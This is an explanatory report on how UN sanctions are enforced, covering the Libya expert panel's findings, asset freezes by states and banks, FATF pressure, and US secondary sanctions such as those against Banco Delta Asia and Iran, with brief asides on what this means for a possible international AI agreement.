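The Italian newspaper Il Foglio had investigated the same ship in August 2025 and returned to it after the panel reported. Its article *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation IRINI on arms trafficking* (2026) reports that the ship's owner, Ahmed Alushibe, denies the accusations against him, and that a European Commission spokesperson says the ship had sailed on under the embargo's exemptions. The newspaper also reports that Brussels, Greece, the Emirates and both Libyan camps negotiated the release in secret, and that a Sudanese paramilitary force was the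 final recipient of the armoured vehicles. These claims may be true, but the panel's finding rests only on the date of an application, a signature and a bill of lading.

In August 2025 Spain intercepted another ship on the same route, the Lila Mumbai, and unloaded ten boats from it at Algeciras. The panel inspected the boats that November and found that six were fast interceptors with weapon mounts. It considered both this cargo and the Aya 1's to be military equipment, but it had no say in Spain's decision to unload the boats or IRINI's decision to let the Aya 1 go.

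### What happened after the report

The panel gave its report to the committee on 19 February 2026. Committee members discussed it on 24 March, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). A committee can question the experts about a report at this stage, but the findings remain the experts' own. The UN limits the length of the main text, so the panel put much of its evidence in annexes, most of which appear only in their original language. The English text, including annexes, was 288 pages long, according to *Leaked UN report reveals Haftar family is smuggling oil and arms* by Middle East Eye, which obtained a copy before the planned release date of 9 April.

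On 14 April the Council voted unanimously to renew the panel until 15 August 2027, according to Security Council Report's *Libya* (2026). Council members had the panel's findings while they negotiated the renewal, but the public and other UN members had to rely on leaks until the UN released the report the Monday after the vote. The panel's next interim report is due in December 2026, according to the UN mission in Libya, UNSMIL.

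The Council's response to the arms findings was mostly verbal. The resolution, reprinted in the Dutch official gazette Officiële bekendmakingen, expresses grave concern about continuing violations and cites the panel's work, but contains no penalty for the five states. The Council has been readier to act on the panel's technical advice, which is easier for fifteen governments to accept because it involves no accusations. In January 2025, it followed a recommendation to let Libya's sovereign wealth fund reinvest some of its frozen cash so that the cash would keep its value. The panel then reported that states and banks found the new rule hard to interpret, and that the committee had received only one request to use it. The April resolution clarified the procedure.

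The panel had also advised the committee to consider listing arms traffickers and ships that illegally exported fuel. The committee has since listed at least two ships. It listed the Avax on 22 July, as announced in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Committee concerning Libya Adds One Vessel to Its Sanctions List* (2026), and the Aegean on 24 November. For a year, unless the committee ends the measures sooner, the Aegean may not carry Libyan petroleum, enter ports or take on fuel.

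It is uncertain whether the Aegean's listing came from panel evidence. The UN notice that Mr. Sanctions reposted does not identify who proposed the ship or supplied the information. It places the Aegean near the anchorage of Benghazi's old harbour on 4 April 2026, seven weeks after the period covered by the panel's report ended. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1941* (2026) gives the same date and place for the Avax.

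The two cases probably share a source, and at least this detail cannot have come from the February report. The panel could have sent it in one of its updates to the committee. A government could equally have supplied it; Libya, for example, has an official contact point for reporting fuel smugglers. The panel's advice to list such ships makes a connection plausible, but the public evidence does not confirm one.

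In those four months, the committee did not list any of the companies that the panel had blamed for arms transfers, including the one that ran the Aya 1. The two ships it did list have consecutive reference numbers, which indicates that it listed no other ship or company between them.

### Silence, pressure and danger

Governments most often frustrate a panel by ignoring it. The Libya panel asked five states about 124 military cargo flights to the country. Two denied that the aircraft had carried anything the embargo covered, one said the flights were supplying its military advisers, and two did not reply. A government that doesn't reply seldom faces any consequence beyond a mention in the report. The panel publishes a log of its correspondence, so outsiders can see whom it asked. If a report shows many unanswered letters and few site visits, its experts were probably working from a distance.

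Governments sometimes try to change a report before it is published. In September 2018 Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, accused Russia of pressing the North Korea panel to remove findings about Russian violations. The panel had amended its report, and the United States blocked the amended version. The experts had to satisfy governments with opposing demands, because any one of those governments could delay publication.

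Leaks are partly a response to this. Once journalists have a draft, nobody can quietly delete a paragraph from it. But a leak also warns the people under investigation, who can move money or ships before the committee acts, and it may expose a source whom the experts meant to disguise in the final text. Governments that share intelligence with a panel notice the leaks and may share less next time.

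Fieldwork can be deadly for experts. On 12 March 2017, armed men killed Zaida Catalán, from Sweden, and Michael Sharp, an American, who were investigating violence in the Kasaï region for the group of experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Their Congolese interpreter, Betu Tshintela, and their motorcycle drivers disappeared. In January 2022 a Congolese military court sentenced about fifty people to death, many of them in their absence, and sentenced an army colonel to ten years in prison. Several observers of the trial doubted that it had established who ordered the killings.

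Two years after the murders, Tunisian police arrested Moncef Kartas, a Tunisian-German arms expert on the Libya panel, when he landed in Tunis, and accused him of spying. Part of the case concerned a receiver that picks up the position signals that aircraft broadcast, an ordinary tool for tracking suspicious flights. The UN maintained that a 1946 convention gave its experts immunity from arrest while on mission. Tunisia disputed that the convention covered Kartas and held him for about two months before a court released him on bail.

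Both cases involved people on short consultancy contracts, without a diplomat's career or institutional backing. Keeping experts out of dangerous places would reduce the risk, but it would also prevent the first-hand observation that the 2006 standards prioritize. Local interpreters and informants are usually at even greater risk, because they have no foreign passport and stay behind when the experts leave.

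Money is also short, because some UN members, above all the United States, pay their dues late or only in part. The Secretariat has responded by freezing recruitment and cutting travel. This harms a small panel more than a large department, because a panel of six may have only one person who understands shipping and only one chance to visit an important port.

### The dispute over bias

Russia and China have long complained that Western experts dominate the panels and that the panels rely too much on Western governments, companies and media. The complaint has some merit, since many of the institutes that train people to trace weapons or money are in Europe and North America, as are many of the firms that sell satellite images and tracking data. Even in the case of the Aya 1, the European mission stopped the ship after a tip from American intelligence, according to Il Foglio.

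Those whom a report criticizes often make a related complaint about its methods. The panel said that the budget of Libya's National Oil Corporation had been used to channel funds to networks linked to armed groups. The company objected that parts of the 2026 report lacked a full review of official sources. Al-Marsad's *NOC Says Security Council Report Contains Data and Methodological Shortcomings* reports that the company promises a documented response. That is the right way to contest a finding, though the company would have to show which figures are wrong.

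Defenders of the panels reply that an expert's nationality matters little if others can check the evidence. The case against the Aya 1's cargo would be just as strong if a Russian expert had assembled it, because it depends on whether the application was late, which others can check. The Libya panel also used its evidence against Western governments. It found Italy in breach, faulted the EU's naval mission, and named the United Kingdom and the United States for withholding information.

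This reply works well for findings that rest on documents, but less well for others in the same report. For example, the panel concluded that the two rival Libyan camps had been cooperating since 2022 to buy military equipment. It attributed the details to unnamed officials, members of armed groups and a private company. The later deliveries to both sides fit this account, but readers have to trust the panel about who negotiated the arrangement.

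Checking a panel's findings cannot reveal what the panel never looked into. If most tips come from a few governments, the panel will pay more attention to their rivals' smuggling than to their own, even when every published finding is accurate. A wider mix of experts would help, as would money for panels to buy more data themselves. Governments that dislike the current sources could also supply better ones, but Russia was among the states that failed to give the Libya panel complete information.

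## How a UN listing becomes a frozen bank account

A UN listing doesn't freeze any money until a bank acts on it. On 5 August 2017, after North Korea tested two intercontinental missiles, the Security Council listed the country's Foreign Trade Bank, which is state-owned and handles much of the country's foreign currency. The Council named the bank directly in resolution 2371, so no committee had to agree to the listing. Every UN member then had a duty to freeze the bank's assets, but how quickly each did so depended on its laws and officials.

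### From the UN notice to the frozen account

The UN's part ends when it notifies governments and publishes the entry. Each government then has to give the name legal force at home.

Some states have laws that make this happen automatically. Canada's regulations on ISIL, Al-Qaida and the Taliban refer to the UN list as it stands at any moment, so no Canadian minister had to sign anything when the committee amended its list on 20 November 2026. The change took effect immediately in Canadian law, according to a notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *November 20, 2026* (2026).

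Other governments must pass a legal instrument for each new name. The European Union freezes assets through regulations that list the people and companies by name, so a UN listing has no EU-wide effect until the EU amends the regulation. The EU added the Foreign Trade Bank on 10 August 2017, five days after the Council listed it. Five days is long enough to empty an account, and some EU members have passed national laws to cover the gap.

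Freezing first and letting the target challenge the freeze afterwards is better than the slower method. The slower method lets an official notice that an entry has no birth date or that nobody has supplied any evidence, but the UN Charter doesn't let a government refuse the name on those grounds. The check therefore seldom changes the outcome, and the delay helps the target. Even in Kadi's case, the EU's highest court accepted that warning him before the first freeze would have defeated the purpose of the freeze.

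Several parts of a government usually share the work. In a report on the North Korea sanctions, Ireland (2019) named its foreign ministry, business ministry and central bank as the responsible authorities. A committee drawn from several departments coordinates them.

The central bank or another financial supervisor then alerts the banks. In Zambia, the deputy governor of the central bank wrote to the heads of all commercial banks and other financial institutions about the updated North Korea lists on 22 November 2017. The letter, Bank of Zambia's *UN Security Council Resolution 2371 (2017) and 2375 (2017)* (2017), came 109 days after the Council had listed the Foreign Trade Bank. A bank that relied on it would have learned of the listing that late, but some Zambian banks probably knew already, because many banks buy screening data from companies that copy UN changes quickly.

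The bank's software compares the listed names and aliases with those of its customers and the parties to each payment. It has to allow for different spellings, because people write Korean or Arabic names in Latin letters in several ways, and this produces many false matches. The Foreign Trade Bank is hard to screen for because a lawful commercial bank in Phnom Penh, the Foreign Trade Bank of Cambodia, has almost the same name and the same initials. An employee has to compare the address and other details before deciding whether the match is real.

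Money held in someone else's name is much harder to find. An asset freeze also covers funds that a listed party owns or controls indirectly, but screening software can't detect a connection that is missing from its data. In an indictment unsealed in May 2020, American prosecutors alleged that people working for the Foreign Trade Bank had moved more than $2.5 billion through over 250 front companies. A search for the bank's name would have missed companies like these. A listed AI developer could also rent computing power through a newly registered company, so someone would have to keep investigating the developer's connections after the listing.

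Once a bank confirms a match, it blocks the account. The money still belongs to the listed party and may earn interest, but nobody can withdraw it without an exemption. For the Foreign Trade Bank, the Council exempted payments for running embassies in North Korea and for aid work coordinated with the UN. A foreign bank that rejects every payment mentioning the Foreign Trade Bank may therefore leave an embassy unable to pay its staff.

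The bank must also report what it has found. The Bank of Zambia asked banks for a monthly return on all accounts, assets and transactions linked to listed North Koreans, within ten working days of the end of each month. A bank that froze an account on the first day of a month could wait about six weeks before telling its supervisor. That delay is acceptable for keeping statistics but too long for tracing money that the customer has moved elsewhere.

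The UN can do little when a state fails to act. According to Small Arms Survey's *UN sanctions and arms embargoes*, a committee can identify violations and recommend to the Council ways to improve follow-up. It cannot fine or suspend a government. Much of the pressure on governments to maintain working systems for freezing assets comes from a body outside the UN.

### The Financial Action Task Force

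The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. It publishes forty recommendations. They are not a treaty, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to follow them, as FATF members or through regional bodies. Two of the recommendations deal with UN asset freezes.

Recommendation 6, on terrorism, requires countries to apply the UN lists for ISIL, Al-Qaida and the Taliban, and to be able to freeze the assets of terrorists they identify themselves. FATF (2026) amended it in June 2026 to include the UN's exemption for humanitarian aid, three and a half years after the Council created that exemption.

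Recommendation 7 covers UN asset freezes meant to stop the financing of weapons of mass destruction, currently those on North Korea and Iran. FATF's *Re-application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* (2025) says this includes the Iran resolutions that snapback restored. China is a FATF member but does not accept that snapback took effect. A country can therefore get a poor grade for ignoring sanctions that two permanent members of the Council, China and Russia, consider void.

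Both recommendations require countries to freeze assets "without delay", which FATF defines as ideally within hours of the UN decision. The aim is to freeze the money before its owner can move it. Canada's automatic rule easily meets this standard. The EU missed it when it took five days to act on the Foreign Trade Bank, and a system in which banks waited for a letter like Zambia's would miss it by months.

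Neither recommendation applies to the other UN sanctions lists, so FATF does not grade countries on whether they freeze the assets of people listed over Libya, Haiti or South Sudan. It also would not grade them on sanctions for breaking an AI agreement, unless its members extended Recommendation 7 or wrote a new one.

FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluations. A team of experts, mostly from other governments, studies a country's laws, visits the country, and questions officials and banks. The team then gives separate grades for the laws and for how well they work in practice. A country with an excellent freezing law can still do badly if its smaller banks never screen their customers.

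FATF reported in April 2022 that 76 percent of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many still struggled to apply them effectively. Those figures cover all forty FATF recommendations, so the record on UN asset freezes alone may be better or worse. A new round of assessments, which puts more emphasis on results, produced its first two reports in December 2025. FATF (2026) adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February, and reports on Canada and Türkiye followed in June, according to the US Treasury (2026).

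Rietbroek, writing for a trade association of sanctions specialists, explains that FATF considers six of its recommendations vital whatever a country's circumstances. A country graded as failing or only partly complying with three or more of them may face a rigorous review. Recommendation 6 is one of the six and Recommendation 7 is not, so a country risks more by neglecting the UN's terrorism lists than by neglecting its North Korea list.

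### Pressure without a Council vote

FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. A country on the grey list has agreed to fix its weaknesses by set deadlines while FATF monitors it more closely, as FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) explains. In June 2026 the grey list ranged from South Sudan and Yemen to Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. The black list is for countries that FATF considers a danger to the wider financial system.

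FATF's expectations of other countries depend on the list, according to *International cooperation* (2026) by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA. Banks need not apply extra checks to customers from grey-listed countries, but should consider FATF's findings when they assess risk. For black-listed countries, FATF calls for extra checks on dealings with Myanmar and for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. The countermeasures against North Korea include closing its banks' foreign branches and ending correspondent relationships, in which banks hold accounts for one another.

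National supervisors pass the lists on to businesses. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), for instance, tells firms to keep up to date with the countries on the grey list. Banks may then ask customers from those countries for more documents, charge them more or turn them away, and investors may go elsewhere. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The effect is hard to estimate because countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that deter investors.

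Governments work to get off the grey list. Algeria and Namibia left it in June 2026 after completing their action plans, and Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left in October. Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq had joined earlier in the year.

None of these changes needed a Security Council vote. FATF's members decide by consensus and none has a formal veto, so it can act against countries that the Council cannot. In 2000, FATF put Russia, a permanent member of the Council, on its first blacklist. Russia passed a law against money laundering and came off the list in 2002.

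At the time, Russia wanted better access to foreign banks, and few FATF members were willing to protect it. Neither is true now. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia have failed. In October 2026 the blacklist still contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

The lists also have less effect on governments that have already lost most of their access to foreign banks. Iran has left most of its FATF action plan undone since 2016. According to FIN-FSA, FATF noted in October 2026 that North Korea had increased its connections with the international financial system despite years of countermeasures.

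Ordinary customers can suffer for their government's failings. FATF tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers and not to disrupt aid or the money that migrants send home. Banks may do so anyway because closing a small account is cheaper than checking it.

An AI agreement could use similar assessments and lists to avoid the veto. They would work best on countries that want foreign investment, and might have little effect on a government that had decided a more powerful AI system was worth losing it.

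### What states tell the UN

The Security Council uses states' own reports to check whether they have acted. Eight of its resolutions on North Korea require every UN member to report on the steps it has taken, normally within 90 days.

Many states miss the reporting deadline or never report. Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* gives the number of states that had reported on five of the resolutions by 6 August 2018, when every deadline had passed.

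| Resolution | Adopted | States that had reported | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2270 | March 2016 | 110 | 57% |
| 2321 | November 2016 | 101 | 52% |
| 2371 | August 2017 | 82 | 42% |
| 2375 | September 2017 | 81 | 42% |
| 2397 | December 2017 | 60 | 31% |

States had less time to report on the later resolutions, so the falling numbers may not mean that governments were losing interest. Still, more than four months after the deadline for reporting on resolution 2397, fewer than a third of states had done so.

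A longer study found the same patchy record. Atwood, Giezendanner and Timmermans (2023), in *The Value of Reporting*, counted 670 reports on the eight resolutions between 2006 and 2022. If all 193 members had filed one report on each resolution, there would have been 1,544. The comparison is rough, because some reports covered several resolutions and the researchers counted corrections separately, but it suggests that members filed well under half of the expected reports.

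European states had the best reporting record and African states the worst, but records varied widely within each region. A country's political and social fragility seemed to explain changes in its reporting better than its income did. The study also found that many reports were vague and gave little detail on how the government applied the sanctions.

A committee can do little about a missing report except ask for it again. The North Korea (1718) committee's *Chair's statement* (2024) noted that a large number of states had yet to report and offered them help, including an optional checklist. Reminders sometimes work. San Marino's *Note verbale dated 21 August 2024* (2024) replied to a note the chair had sent on 2 August and provided the country's report on resolution 2397, which was more than six years late.

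Qatar (2024) filed its report on the same resolution that December, stating that it had no financial ties with North Korea, had shut down all North Korean businesses and had removed all North Korean workers. A government can therefore act on a resolution long before reporting on it, or report on time without freezing anything. Reporting rates are better evidence of how seriously governments take reporting than of how much money they have frozen.

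If states had to report on their compliance with an AI agreement, an agency would likewise learn more from a list of the data centres a government had inspected, with dates and findings, than from a statement that its laws complied.

### Why states fail to act

A government may fail to freeze an account because it has no suitable law, lacks the staff and systems, or does not want to. The result can be the same in each case, but each problem needs a different remedy.

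| What is missing | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Officials want to freeze an account but have no legal power to do so, or only after a long procedure | Model laws, help with drafting, a FATF action plan |
| Capacity | The law exists, but alerts arrive late and banks do not screen | Training, more staff, shared screening data |
| Will | The government enforces other financial rules but overlooks one target | Publicity, and penalties from states or markets |

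Iran shows that these causes can be hard to separate. FIN-FSA reports FATF's finding that Iranian law lacks a proper system for freezing assets and leaves room for exceptions to the offence of financing terrorism. These are gaps in the law, and Iran made limited progress in 2026 by developing a framework to receive freezing requests from abroad. But the government has left most of its action plan undone for ten years, so a shortage of legal drafters is unlikely to be the only reason the gaps remain.

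States lack the capacity to carry out sanctions more often than the disputes in the Council might suggest. For *Integrating UN Sanctions for Peace and Security* (2010), Cortright, Lopez and colleagues interviewed dozens of UN officials, diplomats and experts. They found that states with few resources often lacked the time or staff to review sanctions lists promptly, and that even senior officials could be unaware of their duties. Computer screening has become much cheaper since then, but people still have to investigate the matches.

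Some interviewees described a milder lack of will. One official said that developing states took less interest in sanctions because they often did not see themselves as players in geopolitics. Others felt that the permanent members wrote the resolutions, chose the names and expected everyone else to follow. Training does not change these attitudes, but giving these governments a larger part in writing the rules might.

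Open refusal is much harder to deal with. In October 2021 the US State Department, citing the UN panel's latest report, accused China and Russia of continuing to condone North Korea's evasion of sanctions (The Korea Times, *US urges full implementation of North Korea sanctions by all UN members*, 2021). The United States is not a neutral judge of either country, but in April 2025 Russia and North Korea themselves confirmed that North Korea was giving Russia military support. Australia's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in a letter that this cooperation violated its resolutions (Larsen, 2025).

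Training or legal drafting would not change such a policy, and Russia can veto any penalty in the Council. The remaining pressure has to come from states with financial power, above all the United States, because so many international payments are in dollars.

### Whether UN sanctions achieve their aims

Even a perfectly enforced freeze may not change what its target does. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers and practitioners led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, made the most thorough attempt so far to measure the effects of UN sanctions. It found success rates of 10 percent for coercion, 28 percent for constraint and 27 percent for signalling.

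The group studied the targeted sanctions the Council had imposed since the end of the Cold War. It divided each set of sanctions into episodes, starting a new episode when the Council substantially changed the measures or the political situation shifted. The same sanctions could therefore be rated a success in one period and a failure in another.

For each episode, the researchers gave coercion, constraint and signalling two scores each. The first measured how far events had turned out as the Council wanted. The second measured how much the UN sanctions had contributed, compared with other factors such as fighting or mediation. The researchers counted sanctions as effective only if both scores were high enough, so a peace agreement that would have happened anyway did not count as a success.

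The second score is the weak point of the method, because UN sanctions rarely operate alone. The United States or the EU often adds its own, and a war may be under way. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape made a similar objection to an earlier and much larger collection of sanctions cases, arguing that military force had decided many of the supposed successes. Biersteker and Eckert's group tried to address this by scoring the sanctions' contribution separately, but that score still rests on the researchers' judgement.

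They also had to work out what the Council was trying to achieve. Security Council Report's *UN Sanctions* (2013) warns that the Council may not explain its strategy and may not even have a coherent one. After the 2012 coup in Guinea-Bissau, for example, the Council banned five people from travelling but froze no assets and appointed no expert panel. This was a feeble attempt to force the army out of politics, but it may have been enough to signal that the coup was unacceptable. Whether researchers judge such sanctions a success therefore depends largely on which aim they assign to them.

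The rates also combine two kinds of failure. Sanctions may fail because the target cares more about its goal than its money, or because states never applied them properly. If poor enforcement explains much of the low rate for coercion, better freezing systems should raise that rate. But if targets refuse to give in, even an AI agency with perfect control over bank accounts would struggle to make a determined government stop a project.

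In a 2018 study of rebel groups, Mitchell Radtke and Hyeran Jo found that UN sanctions could help reduce fighting when the rebels were unable to replace the income they had lost. This fits UNITA, which depended heavily on diamonds, though sanctions were only part of the pressure on it.

North Korea has had more opportunity to adapt. The UN's sanctions on it are the most comprehensive now in force, but they have not made it give up nuclear weapons. They may still have limited some of its trade. 38 North's *North Korea’s Trading of Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022) used a statistical trade database to examine the embargo on small arms and concluded that it was broadly having its intended effect, though some recent trends deserved attention. This is useful evidence about recorded trade, but the data omit smuggling, so a fall in the figures could mean either that North Korea traded fewer weapons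 or that it hid more of them.

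## Why US banks and US law carry so much of the weight

A UN sanctions committee can reach a bank only through the bank's government. The US Treasury can often threaten the bank itself, even one with no branch in the United States, because almost every bank with international business needs dollars. The dollar was on one side of 89 percent of currency trades in April 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements, and most dollar payments between countries pass through banks in New York.

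### How two foreign banks pay each other in dollars

Foreign banks make these payments through their correspondent accounts at American banks. Suppose a company in Vietnam buys a machine from a company in Türkiye for $200,000.

1. The buyer asks its bank in Hanoi to pay, and the bank deducts $200,000 from the buyer's balance.
2. The Hanoi bank keeps its own dollars in an account at a bank in New York. It sends that bank an instruction, usually over SWIFT, a network based in Belgium that carries messages between banks but no money.
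3. The New York bank compares the names in the message with US sanctions lists. If it finds no match, it deducts $200,000 from the Hanoi bank's account.
4. It passes the money to a second New York bank, where the seller's bank in Istanbul has an account. The money moves through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or CHIPS, a private system owned by large banks.
5. The second New York bank checks the names again and adds $200,000 to the Istanbul bank's account.
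6. The Istanbul bank credits the seller.

The dollars stay in the United States, and only their ownership changes. If both foreign banks use the same New York bank, it can settle the payment by changing two entries in its own books. Hong Kong has a system that clears dollar payments locally, but HSBC, which settles them, has a large American business to lose.

A New York bank must stop a payment involving someone on the US sanctions list, even if neither the buyer's country nor the seller's has sanctioned that person. Some foreign banks avoided this by removing names from their payment messages. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. It paid almost $9 billion and lost the right to clear some of its dollar payments for a year.

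Secondary sanctions are penalties that one country threatens against foreigners who deal with a party it has sanctioned. They apply even when a payment has no connection to the United States. For example, the US Treasury can warn a foreign bank that if it keeps serving a North Korean company, even in euros, American banks will have to close its correspondent accounts. The bank would then struggle to make dollar payments for any customer, and few clients are worth that risk to it.

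### Banco Delta Asia

The US Treasury used this power against a bank in Macau, a Chinese territory, before the UN had any sanctions on North Korea. In *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution of Primary* (2005), FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, accused the bank of serving North Korean agencies and front companies for over twenty years. It alleged that senior bank officials had accepted large cash deposits that included counterfeit dollars. Banco Delta Asia was the fourth smallest commercial bank in Macau, with about 340 employees and $35 million in equity.

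The Treasury acted under section 311 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It had to consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, but it needed only "reasonable grounds" for its finding and didn't need a court's permission. If a bank sues, the Treasury can show classified evidence to the judge alone. Unlike the European Commission in Kadi's case, it can get that evidence from its own country's intelligence agencies.

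The finding itself closed no accounts. The Treasury had only proposed a rule to ban American banks from holding correspondent accounts for Banco Delta Asia, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern*, and it did not make the rule final until March 2007. Before then, other banks broke off ties with Banco Delta Asia and its customers panicked, according to *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea*. Macau's government took over running the bank. The authorities there froze 50 North Korean accounts worth $24 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*.

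That was a small sum even for North Korea. The larger effect was on banks the Treasury had not named. Stuart Levey, the Treasury official in charge, said in 2006 that about two dozen financial institutions had reduced or ended their business with North Korea. Levey had an interest in presenting the policy as a success, but his account fits how banks treated Banco Delta Asia. FinCEN had also warned American banks that North Korea might be looking for banking services elsewhere.

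It is less clear that the bank knowingly laundered money. Ernst & Young reviewed its operations and found poor bookkeeping, including a North Korean account that staff had missed during the freeze. The bank blamed outdated technology. But a bank that loses its foreign partners within days has little chance to contest the evidence before the damage is done.

The United States also found the pressure hard to reverse. Because of the frozen money, North Korea stayed away from nuclear talks, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. In 2007 Washington agreed to release the money, but banks were too afraid to handle it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to pass it to Russia's central bank, which sent it to a small Russian bank where North Korea had an account. FinCEN did not withdraw its finding against Banco Delta Asia until 2020.

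### Iran after 2018

Banco Delta Asia was a tiny bank with few defenders. Iran was a much harder test, because the Security Council had lifted most of its sanctions on the country and the EU wanted to keep trading with it. Under a 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, and by November his administration had restored the US sanctions, including the secondary ones.

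The French oil company Total had signed a contract the year before to develop part of a huge Iranian gas field. It announced that it would have to leave unless it got a US waiver, because American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. It got no waiver and left. Peugeot, Siemens and the shipping company Maersk also stopped or wound down business in Iran. Trade in goods between the EU and Iran fell from about €18 billion in 2018 to about €5 billion in 2019.

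The EU tried to stop its companies from leaving Iran by updating its Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids EU companies and citizens to comply with certain foreign sanctions. A company that left because of US sanctions was in theory breaking European law, but it could usually say it had left for commercial reasons, and it had more to fear from losing its American business than from a European fine. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a legal brief by a Palestinian human rights group, notes that EU members have applied the statute rarely and inconsistently.

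Even the European Investment Bank, which is owned by the EU's member states, would not take the risk. The EU made it eligible to lend in Iran in 2018, but its president, Werner Hoyer, said doing so would endanger the bank's business because it raised much of its money on international markets. An AI agency that borrowed or invested in dollars would face the same choice, whatever its founding treaty allowed.

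France, Germany and the United Kingdom also set up their own payment channel, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), in January 2019. According to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, they knew the renewed US sanctions would hold back European trade with Iran. INSTEX was meant to match debts so that no money had to cross the border. A European company that owed for Iranian goods would pay a European company that had sold medicine to Iran. Inside Iran, the buyer of the medicine would pay the Iranian exporter.

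INSTEX completed one transaction, an export of medical goods in early 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, voted to dissolve it in March 2023. In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), the three founders blamed Iran, which they accused of blocking every later proposal for political reasons. They also reported strong demand from European exporters, mainly in the humanitarian sector.

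Iran's refusal may explain why there was no second transaction, but a more basic problem was the shortage of Iranian exports to Europe. INSTEX worked by matching debts, which requires trade in both directions, and European refiners had stopped buying oil, Iran's main export to Europe. INSTEX also dealt mostly in food and medicine, which US sanctions already exempted, so it never tested whether Europeans could pay for something the US had forbidden.

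The American sanctions did great economic damage without UN support, but they did not bring Iran back to negotiate the broader deal that Trump wanted. Instead, Iran began to exceed the limits on its nuclear work in 2019. Driving companies out of a country is therefore not always enough to change its government's policy.

### What the United States could not do alone in 2020

In 2020 the United States tried to bring back the UN sanctions as well. The UN arms embargo on Iran was about to expire, and on 14 August the Council voted on an American draft resolution to extend it. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted in favour. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained, so the draft had too few votes to pass even without a veto.

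Six days later the United States invoked snapback. Under resolution 2231, if a participant in the nuclear deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the earlier UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected this argument because the United States had left the deal two years earlier.

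In September the United States declared the sanctions back in force, but hardly anyone else acted as if they were. The Council's presidents took no steps to restore them, and the Secretary-General said he could not proceed while the sanctions' status was uncertain. The Secretariat did not revive the old Iran committee or recruit a panel of experts, and other governments did not put the previously sanctioned names back into their laws.

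The United States could still use its own law. Two days after it declared that the UN sanctions had returned, Trump signed an order threatening sanctions on anyone who sold conventional weapons to Iran. An arms dealer with a dollar account had reason to take that threat seriously, regardless of the Council's position. The Biden administration withdrew the declaration in February 2021. Three European governments that had never left the deal completed snapback in 2025.

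### What the UN adds to American sanctions

The United States can do much alone, but it still spends months negotiating UN resolutions, partly because some governments rarely impose sanctions without one. Singapore, for example, has applied UN sanctions for decades but has seldom added its own, though it did so against Russia in 2022. Its government must act on a UN listing, while a US listing may only deter banks there from dealing with the target.

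Governments can also use a resolution to justify national measures that go much further than its text. In June 2010 the Council adopted resolution 1929 on Iran, whose preamble noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear work. The Council did not ban trade in Iranian oil, and Russia and China would not have accepted such a ban. But within weeks the EU had barred new investment in Iran's oil and gas industry, and Japan and South Korea soon adopted their own measures, citing the resolution.

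The US Congress tied its secondary sanctions to the UN list in a law signed on 1 July 2010. A foreign bank could lose its American correspondent accounts for helping anyone whose assets the Council had frozen under its Iran resolutions. A bank could therefore lose its dollar business over a UN listing that its own government had ignored or been slow to enforce.

Panels of experts supply evidence in the same way. In July 2013 Panama stopped the Chong Chon Gang, a North Korean ship carrying Cuban weapons, including fighter aircraft, under sacks of sugar. The UN panel on North Korea inspected the cargo and traced the ship to Ocean Maritime Management. The UN committee listed the company on 28 July 2014, and the US Treasury added it to its own sanctions list two days later.

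The Treasury could have relied on American intelligence, but a panel's report is public and does not come from Washington, so a European minister or a bank in Dubai can act on it more easily. Under an AI agreement, published findings from an international inspectorate might also make it easier for foreign governments and banks to act, even if the inspectorate could not punish anyone.

### US sanctions on international officials

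The United States has also used its sanctions against international bodies. In February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which allows sanctions on people who help the International Criminal Court (ICC) investigate Americans or citizens of allies such as Israel. The ICC, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024.

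The United States and Israel are not among the 125 members of the International Criminal Court. The court's founding treaty lets it try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, but the US government wants to limit its powers to citizens of member states, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026).

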